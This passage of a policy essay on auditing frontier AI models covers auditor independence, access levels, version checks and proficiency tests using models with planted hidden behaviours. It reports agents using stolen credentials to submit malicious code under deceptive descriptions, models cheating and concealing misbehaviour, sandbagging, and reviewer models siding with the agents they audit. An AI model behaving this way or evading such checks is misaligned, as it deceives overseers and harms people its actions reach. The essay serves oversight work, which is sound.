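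These formulas don't determine how many faults a large panel would miss. If no reviewer can find certain faults, adding reviewers barely helps, but if faults only vary in how hard they are to find, it can help a lot. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate both cases for reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44 between their misses. A panel of nine would miss 4.6% of faults in the first case and 0.9% in the second. Data on pairs of reviewers can't show which case applies.

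The METR team depended on a shared component in this way. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and about 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had a second instance review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the submission.

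The second opinion contained the same error as the first. This doesn't prove that the shared model caused it, since another company's model might have been just as charitable. The team also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, though they noticed no lies. They are surely right that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI, but that doesn't justify using the developer's own model.

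An auditor who borrows the developer's interpretability tools may do even worse. If the developer has retrained the model until a tool finds nothing, the remaining faults are ones the tool can't detect, so an auditor who runs it the same way will miss nearly all of them, however honest the auditor is and whoever pays. Natural language autoencoders are also tied to the developer because they consist of specially trained copies of the model they describe, so even one that the auditor trains starts from the developer's model. A simple probe that the auditor trains on its own examples has less in common with the developer's methods.

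An ordinary program is better than an AI model for any check it can do. For example, a short script can compare a coding model's report of the tests it ran with the machine's log. For questions that require judgement, the auditor could use a model from another company. Using a rival's commercial service would expose the developer's secrets to a competitor, but an openly available model can run on the developer's own machines. Even if that model is weaker than the developer's best one, it may catch more of the faults that the developer missed. People should also read some passages that no AI has selected.

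Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how much these choices might matter. In their worst case, an outside firm that uses the developer's model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults the developer missed, compared with 51.6% for an in-house team that uses different models. They chose the inputs themselves, left out faults that human auditors might find on their own, and warn that the figures depend on these assumptions. The result suggests that hiring an outside firm may achieve little if the firm uses the developer's tools.

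### What access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), argues for deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the results depend heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't study the system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that the developer could later remove.

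Besides the weights and activations, white-box access includes gradients, which show how a small change in one number would alter the output. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, as in the British sandbagging game. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

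Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers training data, code, deployment records and the developer's own test results. It helps the auditor decide where to look and can also explain a finding, as when Anthropic's researchers traced a model's habit of answering in Russian to faulty training data.

Google argued to EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. AuditBench has since given it some support, because the best tool in that benchmark was a black-box one. But the tool made the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which an ordinary chat service may not allow. An auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box tool, so the result is a reason to choose tools carefully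 rather than to accept less access.

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of leading models had worked with only black-box access and a few documents. Developers have since given auditors more access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw written reasoning, a version of it without safeguards, and information about internal incidents. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, four developers let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR (2026) says the depth of that access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

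Most of this is grey-box or documentary access. An interpretability audit needs at least the model's activations, so Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI, described above, is an important exception. METR's June evaluation also shows why access to outputs alone may soon not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such conduct. If a later model misbehaved much less, an evaluator would have to determine whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release can't settle this, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

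### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues turned differences in access into their scale of AI Assurance Levels. The feasibility column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions for weeks or a few months, with written reasoning and some internal information | Most of what the company states | Already achievable |
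| AAL-2 | Grey-box access for months, with samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models over several years, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
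| AAL-4 | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of sites and hardware | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

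The third column is the most useful to someone reading a report. At AAL-1, an auditor might write that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That should do little to reassure a customer who suspects the company of hiding something. Brundage and colleagues think even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. The levels therefore differ from the Common Criteria's EALs, which don't primarily concern deception by the vendor.

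An audit may not fit a single level. The METR team read raw transcripts, interviewed nine researchers in some depth and studied a serious incident, which resembles AAL-2. But they had six days on site, relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and couldn't query the main model, which is less access than AAL-1 would normally give. An interpretability auditor could likewise have the full weights of one model and still rely on the developer for every fact about its origin. Calling such an audit AAL-3 because of the white-box access would be misleading.

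The scale also barely covers shared tools. Its summary of the levels requires several teams with "no shared dependencies" only at AAL-4. But the joint-miss calculation applies equally to an AAL-1 audit, and using a second company's model as the investigator doesn't need technology that is years away.

### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

An auditor who receives a model from its developer usually also takes the developer's word that customers use the same version. Developers keep many versions of a model, so even an honest one could send the wrong version. The audited version may also be out of date, like the early snapshot in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

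The simplest check is to compare a digital fingerprint of the copy the auditor examined with one of the copy on the servers that answer customers. A fingerprint changes if even one weight changes. The auditor can compute the first, but if the developer alone computes the second, the auditor must again rely on the developer's statement. Fingerprints also change for fairly innocent reasons, such as compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run.

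At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures, in which the auditor sends the same prompts to the audited copy and the public service and compares the answers, or preferably the probabilities behind them. If the two clearly differ on 1% of ordinary prompts, 500 random prompts will show a difference more than 99% of the time. If they differ on only one prompt in a million, 500 prompts will almost certainly miss it. Signatures are therefore good at catching a mix-up between versions but poor at ruling out a narrow change.

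At AAL-4, the hardware would certify which software it had loaded. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that this proves which software ran but not that it behaved well. They also caution that methods for verifying a model's computations are not ready for production use on frontier models.

These checks also have to cover the standing instructions, filters and tools around the model. A developer can change these in an afternoon, so one check at the time of the audit is not enough. Later checks are more informative if the auditor chooses when to run them. A developer that intended to deceive the auditor would still have an advantage, because it runs the computers the model runs on. The auditor's best protection is to compare sources that would be hard to keep consistent with a false account, such as computing records, tests from ordinary customer accounts and conversations with staff.

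### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can help an auditor only if they know what they may say. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

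Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, accusing her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

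OpenAI disputes this. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

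The published evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both may be partly true. A company can want its staff to talk to an auditor and still object to how one employee did so. Outsiders don't know which rule OpenAI thinks Korbak broke, so they can't judge whether it was reasonable.

The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which it included in its embedded assessments in November. A chilling effect on staff would be much harder to see, because an auditor has no way of knowing when an employee has decided it is safer not to mention a worrying experiment.

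Clear terms could reduce this risk without letting employees share everything. Before the work starts, the developer and auditor could agree in writing on which subjects staff may discuss and on a secure way to pass on documents. Employees who kept to those terms would be protected from dismissal for doing so. If the developer alleged a breach, somebody outside both organisations could review the material and decide whether one had occurred.

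### Auditors who also sell tools

Interpretability companies may have a commercial reason to protect a model as well as its developer. Goodfire and Apollo Research, for example, both examine models and sell products. This affects which audits they should take on, though it doesn't show that their findings are biased.

Suppose a company helps a developer train a model not to cheat on coding tasks, and a year later the developer hires the same company to audit the model for cheating. The company is a separate organisation from the developer, but it is reviewing its own work. If it finds cheating, it has to report that its work failed, and future customers may read the report. Even a company willing to do so could miss the cheating, because its tool guided the training and any cheating that survived is probably of a kind the tool doesn't detect.

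A firm that sells a tool but doesn't help train the model has a milder conflict of interest. It still wants to keep the customer and would rather not discover that its product missed something. An auditor that only buys the tool has less reason to defend it.

A complete ban on toolmakers would exclude the people who understand their own tools best, in a field where skilled people are scarce. An audit firm that had just bought a tool might misread its output, as the AuditBench agents often did.

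A reasonable compromise would bar a toolmaker from auditing any model it helped to train, or any later model built from the same weights. In other cases, the toolmaker could work under a lead auditor who has nothing to sell to the developer. The lead auditor would choose the questions, test the tool on models with planted behaviours that the toolmaker had never seen, and use at least one method from another source. The toolmaker's staff would run the tool and explain its output but would have no say in the verdict.

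### Secrecy and secure access

Developers have good reasons not to give auditors everything. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and the weights need protection too. Training records may contain personal data. METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for developers to review outside reports for secrets. But it warned readers not to treat its June evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

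Auditors can do most of their work without taking away copies of the model or the developer's documents. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model, including training it, but can't copy the weights. For an interpretability audit, this is almost as good as having the weights, as long as the connection is fast enough and nobody has to approve each experiment. The most sensitive documents can stay on the developer's premises, where a few members of the audit team can read them under a strict confidentiality agreement.

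The auditor also has secrets to protect, because a developer that can watch the tests can learn the prompts. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, could run the auditor's tests on the developer's model without showing either party the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report trials of this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a software framework from the organisation OpenMined.

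They also suggest having an AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. This needs more care than the other arrangements. If the developer's own model writes the summary, that model has the same blind spots as the system under audit, and the auditor can't see what it left out. It would be better to use a model the auditor has chosen, and to let a cleared member of the team compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

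OpenAI's decision to lock away the model behind the Hugging Face attack was a sensible precaution, since the model had just organised a break-in and may also have contained valuable research secrets. But locking it away prevented the investigators from testing what it would do in other circumstances. After such an incident, a developer could keep an encrypted copy of the model and let an auditor experiment on it using a machine with no network connection, supervised by security staff from both organisations.

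## Accrediting auditors by testing them

An auditor with full access to the right model and no financial tie to its developer can still miss what is wrong with the model. Customers can judge an auditor's skill no better than they can judge the model, so they need someone else to assess the auditor. An accreditation body could check that an auditing organisation has sound procedures, qualified staff and proper records. Existing schemes mostly check procedures, but an organisation with excellent procedures may still find nothing. The accreditation body could also give the auditors a model with a known fault and see whether they find it.

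### What the existing standards require

Five international standards cover the bodies involved.

| Standard | Whom it covers | Test of skill |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Comparison with other laboratories, where available and appropriate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | None of its own; it refers to ISO/IEC 17025 for testing |
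| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | They must take account of laboratories' results in proficiency tests |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisations that run proficiency tests | Rules for running the tests competently |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Staff must show knowledge and experience |

ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), comes closest to requiring a test of skill. It defines proficiency testing as comparing laboratories' results to judge each participant against criteria fixed in advance. For example, an organiser might send the same water sample to thirty laboratories and compare their lead measurements. But the standard requires such comparisons only "where available and appropriate". Under guidance from the European association of accreditation bodies (EA, 2021), a laboratory may use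 proficiency tests, other comparisons or both.

Accreditation bodies have tightened this a little. ILAC (2024), the policy of their international association, allows other comparisons only when proficiency tests are unavailable or unsuitable. The British accreditation body is consulting on a similar policy, and UKAS (2026) describes procedures for monitoring the validity of results as mandatory for laboratories. But nobody appears to run proficiency tests for interpretability audits, so a firm could in principle satisfy ISO/IEC 17025 without taking one. An accreditation body might also class these audits as inspections, which depend more on expert judgement. ILAC (2014), an earlier version of the international policy, stated that proficiency testing was not usual in accrediting most types of inspection.

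The rules for test organisers and accreditation bodies depend on there being a suitable test. MT Lectures' *Conformity Assessment* (2023) notes that ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to consider laboratories' performance in proficiency tests. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run these tests. ANAB, an American accreditation body, points out in *ISO/IEC 17043* that a proficiency test can also reveal an emerging problem at an organisation that seemed competent.

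ISO/IEC 42006, the only one of the five written for AI, adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). It sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new (BSI, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). The clauses listed in ISO (2025) cover conflicts of interest, how staff demonstrate knowledge and experience, and how long an audit should take, but none is devoted to proficiency testing. The lack of such a clause may be reasonable for people who examine a company's management procedures. But ISO also says the standard can form part of schemes that certify AI products, where certifiers would need to find faults in the products themselves.

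### When a paying client's product is the test

The proficiency test that American Common Criteria laboratories must pass is an ordinary commercial job. Under the rules in *NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* (Leaman, 2014), a new laboratory evaluates a real product for a paying vendor while NIAP, the government body that runs the scheme, oversees the work. The laboratory passes if its verdicts are accurate, its staff understand the prescribed tests and its records are in order. It may not consult on the same product.

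Testing a laboratory on a real product is realistic, and NIAP's reviewers can reject a verdict that the evidence doesn't support. But nobody knows how many faults the product has, so no one can calculate the laboratory's detection rate. If the laboratory and the reviewers overlook the same flaw, the laboratory passes.

Assessors also visit the laboratory, typically two of them for two days. They work through checklists, interview staff, and read training records and old evaluation files. If an employee can't answer a question, knowing whom to ask is usually enough. Visits are a sensible way to check whether a laboratory is well run, and they would also be useful for AI auditors, who have to protect a developer's secrets and keep records that others can check. An earlier bulletin, NIST (2008), called proficiency tests and visits "two critical, but separate, activities", and an AI scheme should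 keep both.

Since 2018 the scheme has also given laboratories penalty points. Under NIST (2018), a laboratory gets one point for a management lapse such as an out-of-date project schedule, three for missing documents or an incomplete report, and five for a security-related issue or an inaccurate description of a product. A laboratory that gets 12 points in a two-year period loses its accreditation until it meets conditions set for its case. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), a web page updated in April 2025, still lists this rule, along with a requirement to complete one commercial evaluation a year.

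Under this points system, a laboratory that files four incomplete reports is suspended, while one that makes two security-related errors gets only 10 points and keeps its accreditation. More importantly, the reviewers can give points only for errors they notice, so a laboratory gets none for missing a vulnerability that nobody else spots.

In the equivalent rules for FIPS 140 laboratories, NIST (2022) warns that "accreditation does not imply a guarantee of laboratory performance." It describes accreditation as a finding of competence and proficiency, but a buyer could easily take "accredited" to mean more than that.

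### A blind test for interpretability auditors

Planted-behaviour models make a better test possible, because the organiser knows the answers. It could work like this:

1. **Build a secret pool.** An organisation that sells neither audits nor tools trains a set of models, each with one hidden behaviour. One might conceal failed tests from users, and another might favour a particular company. The organisation plants the behaviours in several different ways, because a tool may find only faults planted in one way.
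2. **Mix in sound models.** These receive a similar amount of extra training, and some acquire harmless quirks. Otherwise an auditor could pass by noticing which models someone had retrained.
3. **Fix the time and the access.** Every auditor gets the same number of days, the same computing budget and the access it would have in a real audit. The models stay on the organiser's machines so that nobody can copy them. The number of faulty models varies from round to round, and the auditors don't know it.
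4. **Ask for findings.** For each model, the auditor either reports no fault or names one behaviour and gives the evidence for it. Graders who don't know which auditor wrote the report decide whether the description matches. Unlike AuditBench, the test allows only one guess per model.
5. **Score both kinds of error.** The organiser counts the planted behaviours that the auditor missed and the sound models that it flagged. Ghanem and Al-Bander want reports to give both rates or neither, because an auditor can catch every fault by flagging every model.
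6. **Replace the pool.** After each round, the organiser retires most of the models and publishes them for research. It keeps a few secret so that it can tell whether the next round is harder.

A scheme that accredits interpretability audits should also test whether interpretability helps. The organiser could pick half the models at random and withhold their internals from the auditors. If an auditor does equally well on both halves, it may be a good auditor, but it hasn't shown that looking inside the models adds anything.

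The accreditation should apply to the team and tools that took the test. Leaman's rules already allow immediate suspension when a laboratory loses key staff. The most important part of an AI audit team may be an AI agent, which its supplier may replace several times a year. A short retest on a few fresh models would show whether the new agent is at least roughly as good as the old one.

Testing an auditor takes a lot of staff time. The blue team in the British sandbagging game had 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, a test with 20 faulty models and 20 sound ones would take 1,280 person-hours, or eight weeks for a team of four. AI agents can do much of the searching, but if the firm's staff check the agents' findings in client work, the test has to leave time for them to do so.

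### What a pass mark can separate

Suppose the test contains 20 planted behaviours and the pass mark is 14. If an auditor finds each behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k behaviours the auditor finds. The table compares this with a longer test that has the same pass mark of 70%.

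| Auditor's true detection rate | Passes with 14 of 20 | Passes with 35 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 65% | 42% | 28% |
| 80% | 91% | 97% |

The shorter test separates good auditors from poor ones fairly well but does little to distinguish between those in the middle. It also gives only a rough estimate of an auditor's true detection rate. If an auditor finds 14 of 20 behaviours, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

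How much a pass means also depends on who applies. Suppose good auditors detect 80% of planted behaviours and weak ones detect 50%. If half the applicants are good, about 94% of those who pass are good. If only one applicant in ten is good, the figure drops to 64%, and more than a third of accredited auditors would miss half of planted behaviours. Weak applicants may well outnumber good ones in a young field, which is a good reason to use the longer test.

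Retakes need limits too. An auditor with a 50% detection rate would have a 26% chance of passing the 20-model test at least once in five attempts. The organiser should publish the number of attempts along with the result.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 behaviours are all different. Suppose the organiser saves money by planting five behaviours in four models each, and an auditor who can recognise a behaviour finds it in all four. The auditor then needs to recognise four of the five behaviours to pass. An auditor with a 50% detection rate passes 19% of the time instead of 6%, and one with an 80% rate passes 74% of the time instead of 91%.

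To limit false alarms, the organiser could fail any auditor who flags more than two of 20 sound models. An auditor with a long-run false-alarm rate of 5% would pass this part of the test 92% of the time, one with a rate of 20% would pass 21% of the time, and one who flags every model would never pass.

An auditor has to pass both parts. A good auditor, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, has about an 84% chance of passing both, so roughly one in six would fail through bad luck. Allowing one retake with fresh models raises that chance to about 98%. It also raises the chance for a weaker auditor, with a 50% detection rate and the same false-alarm rate, from 5% to 10%, which seems acceptable.

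### Covert tests and repeat audits

Auditors who know they are being tested will assign their best people and work longer hours, so a client who pays for a routine audit may get less thorough work. To measure ordinary work, the organiser would need ordinary clients to submit models with planted behaviours as if for a routine audit.

It would be hard to test an auditor covertly with a fake client, because there are few frontier developers and the auditor would notice a new one. A real developer would therefore have to cooperate by including a planted model among the snapshots it supplies for a genuine audit. The organiser would reveal the test after the auditor had submitted its draft but before anyone published or relied on it. Because the developer would know about the test, it could not take part in the grading.

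A single failure in a covert test is weak evidence of low skill. An auditor that detects 80% of faults would miss at least one of three planted faults about half the time. Covert tests are therefore better for checking effort, using faults that any careful auditor would find 98% of the time. A careful auditor has only a 6% chance of missing any of three such faults, so an auditor that misses two probably did not look for them.

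Repeat audits can help show how well auditors handle faults that nobody planted, which tests with planted faults can't do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with equivalent access could redo an audit, and that overseers could track how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. An oversight body would choose a random sample of completed audits to repeat, much as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

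Auditors can disagree without either being careless. If two auditors each find 80% of faults and their errors are unrelated, there is a 32% chance that only one of them will find a given fault. The overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose auditor A finds 12 faults and auditor B finds 10, including 8 of A's. B found two thirds of the faults that A found, so if B also finds about two thirds of all faults, there are about 15 in total. Together they found 14, which suggests that they missed about one.

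This estimate is too optimistic when both auditors tend to miss the same faults, so the repeat auditor should use different tools. Repeating an audit also requires the exact model snapshot and enough records to reconstruct the original work. Common Criteria laboratories already have to keep, normally for at least five years, records that let an independent body see what they did and agree with the verdict. Developers would also have to keep the snapshots, with appropriate security.

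### Objections to accrediting auditors this way

Auditors will train for the test, and to some extent they should, because people and AI agents learn to find hidden behaviours by practising on many kinds. But they may instead learn the habits of whoever builds the pool. The organiser can check for this by including kinds of behaviour that have never appeared before and scoring them separately. If an auditor finds 90% of the familiar kinds but only 40% of the new ones, much of their success on the familiar kinds comes from knowing the test.

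The test models will also be hard to keep secret. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in the United States after some of its staff used stolen information about which audits the regulator would inspect to revise the paperwork beforehand. The case also covered employees who cheated on internal training exams. Auditors would be at least as tempted to get advance information about the test models. Keeping the models on the organiser's machines would help, as would giving each auditor a slightly different set so that a leak could be traced.

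The more serious objection is that planted faults are unlike real ones, so an auditor who scores well on them may still miss real faults. No test design fully answers this, but developers could improve the test by donating snapshots of models in which they later found and confirmed a real fault, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages. These snapshots would still over-represent faults that somebody managed to find, and the organiser could use only cases that the developer had not published.

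A poor score is easier to interpret than a good one. If behaviours were planted using several methods and an auditor finds few of them, customers have little reason to trust its clean reports. The test is therefore more useful for excluding weak auditors than for certifying strong ones.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against standards that lock in immature practices, and interpretability tools have changed a great deal in two years. A test of results is less likely to do this than a list of approved methods, because auditors may use any method that finds the faults. The 2017 revision of ISO/IEC 17025 similarly replaced some prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones. But a test can lock in the definition of a fault. If the test pool contains only deceptive chatbots, auditors will neglect agents that misbehave on long tasks.

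Government testers have made this kind of mistake before. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that for many years NIST's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. NIST began measuring them in 2019, after outside researchers drew attention to the problem, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. An AI test organiser should accept proposals for new behaviours from outsiders. If it rejects one, it should publicly explain why once the explanation would no longer give away the answers.

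Strict entry rules can protect established firms. A large consultancy can manage eight weeks of unpaid work, but a university group with a better method may not be able to. Fees from established auditors, or a public grant, could cover the costs of small applicants that first pass a short screening test. The scheme should also not require degrees or years of experience when the test can measure skill directly. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do narrower technical work on audits, and would offer extra training to academic researchers. Both measures would help newcomers, provided that established auditors don't write the test.

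Every auditor might fail the test. One as good as AuditBench's best tool, which has a 58% success rate, would reach the pass mark of 14 out of 20 only about one time in five. If nobody passed, the organiser would come under pressure to lower the pass mark, because an accreditation scheme with no accredited auditors looks like a failure. It should instead publish the scores and accredit no one. Customers would learn what current methods can do, and developers could still hire the best available auditor without giving the public the impression that its clean reports mean much.

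Accreditation could also cover specific types of hidden behaviour instead of a whole firm or method. An auditor that detects 85% of models that conceal failed tests, but 30% of models with secret loyalties, might qualify to search only for concealed test failures. Brundage and colleagues propose specialty endorsements for fields such as alignment and cybersecurity. Endorsements for types of hidden behaviour would apply the same idea more narrowly, though each would need enough test models to support it.

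### Who could run the scheme

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The PCAOB inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval. It could pay its staff more than a government agency could, and it could fine auditors as well as revoke their accreditation. To keep it from serving one country or industry, several governments would appoint its board members, many of whom would come from outside AI and auditing.

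Some evidence suggests that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors whose governments refused inspections. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report doubts about a client's survival and serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspections differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The study also measured the effect of inspecting completed audits, not of testing auditors with planted errors, which the PCAOB does not do.

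Government institutes are better placed to build the test. The UK's AI Security Institute already has experience from the sandbagging game. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in areas such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those with grey-box or white-box access, because the information is sensitive and the claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests, governance and security. In a large jurisdiction, the public body might need hundreds of employees.

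Their study describes how other industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement finds more faults. A government institute that audits models itself would compete with the auditors it tests. If it runs the proficiency test, its own audit teams should take the test too, with another country's institute supplying the models.

A professional body would accredit people rather than firms, as medical and engineering bodies do. This makes it harder for a disgraced auditor to start again under a new company name. Brundage and colleagues also cite research showing that financial audits had better results when the lead auditor was required to sign the findings. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the British government has a roadmap to professionalise third-party AI assurance, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework. But a profession that sets its own exam has a reason to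 choose a pass mark its members can reach, and an exam taken by one person doesn't measure a team that relies on AI agents.

In September 2026 the British government published a toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector. It includes testing by people independent of the project team but, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, doesn't specify how independent they should be.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have had the state license competing private organisations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted it, has continued to campaign for licensed verifiers, which it calls "independent verification organizations". Competition could encourage better methods, but developers could also shop for the easiest verifier, and legal protection would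 make an easy certificate more valuable. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone else worse off. If a state did license competing verifiers, it could at least compare them by making them all take the same secret test.

The EU already has private certifiers, known as notified bodies, which national authorities designate to check regulated products. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a notified body to assess some high-risk systems and lets companies assess the rest themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the article doesn't address whether the assessor shares tools with the company or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Most duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so the EU could try proficiency tests on prospective notified bodies before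 then. However, these bodies assess particular uses of AI, and the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which those uses may be built.

The most practical arrangement would have a government institute build and run the test, and an independent board decide on accreditation using the results, site visits and repeat audits. The institute would then have no accredited auditors to defend, and the board would be unable to make the test easier in order to accredit more auditors. Several countries could share the pool and the cost of replacing it.

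### Making revocation a credible threat

The threat of losing accreditation deters careless work only if auditors believe it could happen. Suppose an auditor can save $200,000 by doing an audit carelessly, and losing its accreditation would cost it $5 million in future business. The risk isn't worth taking if the chance of revocation is above 4%. If no auditor has ever lost its accreditation, as with the Common Criteria licences discussed above, the auditor may reasonably put the chance much lower.

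Fixed thresholds for suspension help because officials don't have to decide whether to make an example of someone. The American points system is a good model, though points would be assigned differently. An AI auditor might get most of its points for missing easy covert faults, failing a retest, or omitting from a report something in its own records, and few for late paperwork. The scheme would automatically suspend an auditor whose points reached a published total, and the auditor could appeal to people who don't work for the scheme.

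The scheme also needs penalties milder than exclusion. If there are only four capable interpretability auditors, removing one may delay several releases, and everyone involved will look for a reason to avoid it. The board could instead suspend the auditor from auditing for one type of model behaviour, require a second auditor on its next three jobs, or stop it from taking new clients while it finishes current work. In the longer run, training more auditors would make each one easier to replace.

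Officials will hesitate less to revoke an auditor's accreditation if they have a plan for its earlier reports. They could announce in advance that a revocation triggers repeat audits of a sample of the auditor's recent work, starting with models still in use. Reports that pass would remain valid, so the board could remove a bad auditor without disowning every report that auditor had signed. The board's income also should not depend on how many auditors it accredits.

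An accreditation body must also control how auditors use its name. Anderson and Fuloria describe a failure to do this with shops' card payment terminals. Banks claimed that the terminals were "Common Criteria Evaluated", and the relevant protection profile set $25,000 as the minimum cost of tampering with one. Researchers found it trivial to tamper with the two most common models. GCHQ, which regulated the British laboratories, disclaimed responsibility because a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminals but nobody had certified them. The bankers' trade association kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential, so no one could discipline the laboratory.

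An accredited AI auditor could sell a quick private review outside the scheme and let the developer advertise the auditor's accreditation. To prevent this, the scheme could require every public mention of an accredited auditor's work to link to a register entry that shows whether the accreditation covered that work. Ignoring this rule should itself be grounds for suspension.

### The case for leaving it to buyers

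Anderson and Fuloria would probably consider much of this a mistake. They write that "regulating the certifiers is very likely to be a bad idea," citing the Common Criteria and Britain's school exams, where official approval makes strict and lenient certifiers look alike. They think certification usually fails because no powerful party is liable when things go wrong.

Anderson and Fuloria preferred the approach emerging in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs power stations and refineries. Plant owners lose money when an attack succeeds, and they understand the equipment and buy enough of it to make demands. Two private certification programmes, Achilles and MUSIC, had begun testing control devices. Shell had agreed to push for Achilles certification in its purchasing requirements, and an ABB controller had earned both certificates. Anderson and Fuloria thought it proper for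 plant owners to drive the process and reasonable for them to have a choice of certifiers.

Some AI customers, such as large banks or cloud companies that would have to pay for a model's mistakes, are in a position like Shell's. They could insist on particular auditors, employ people to read the auditors' reports, and drop an auditor that missed something. They might do this faster than a public board and with fewer political worries. The market could also support auditors with new methods before any official test covers those methods.

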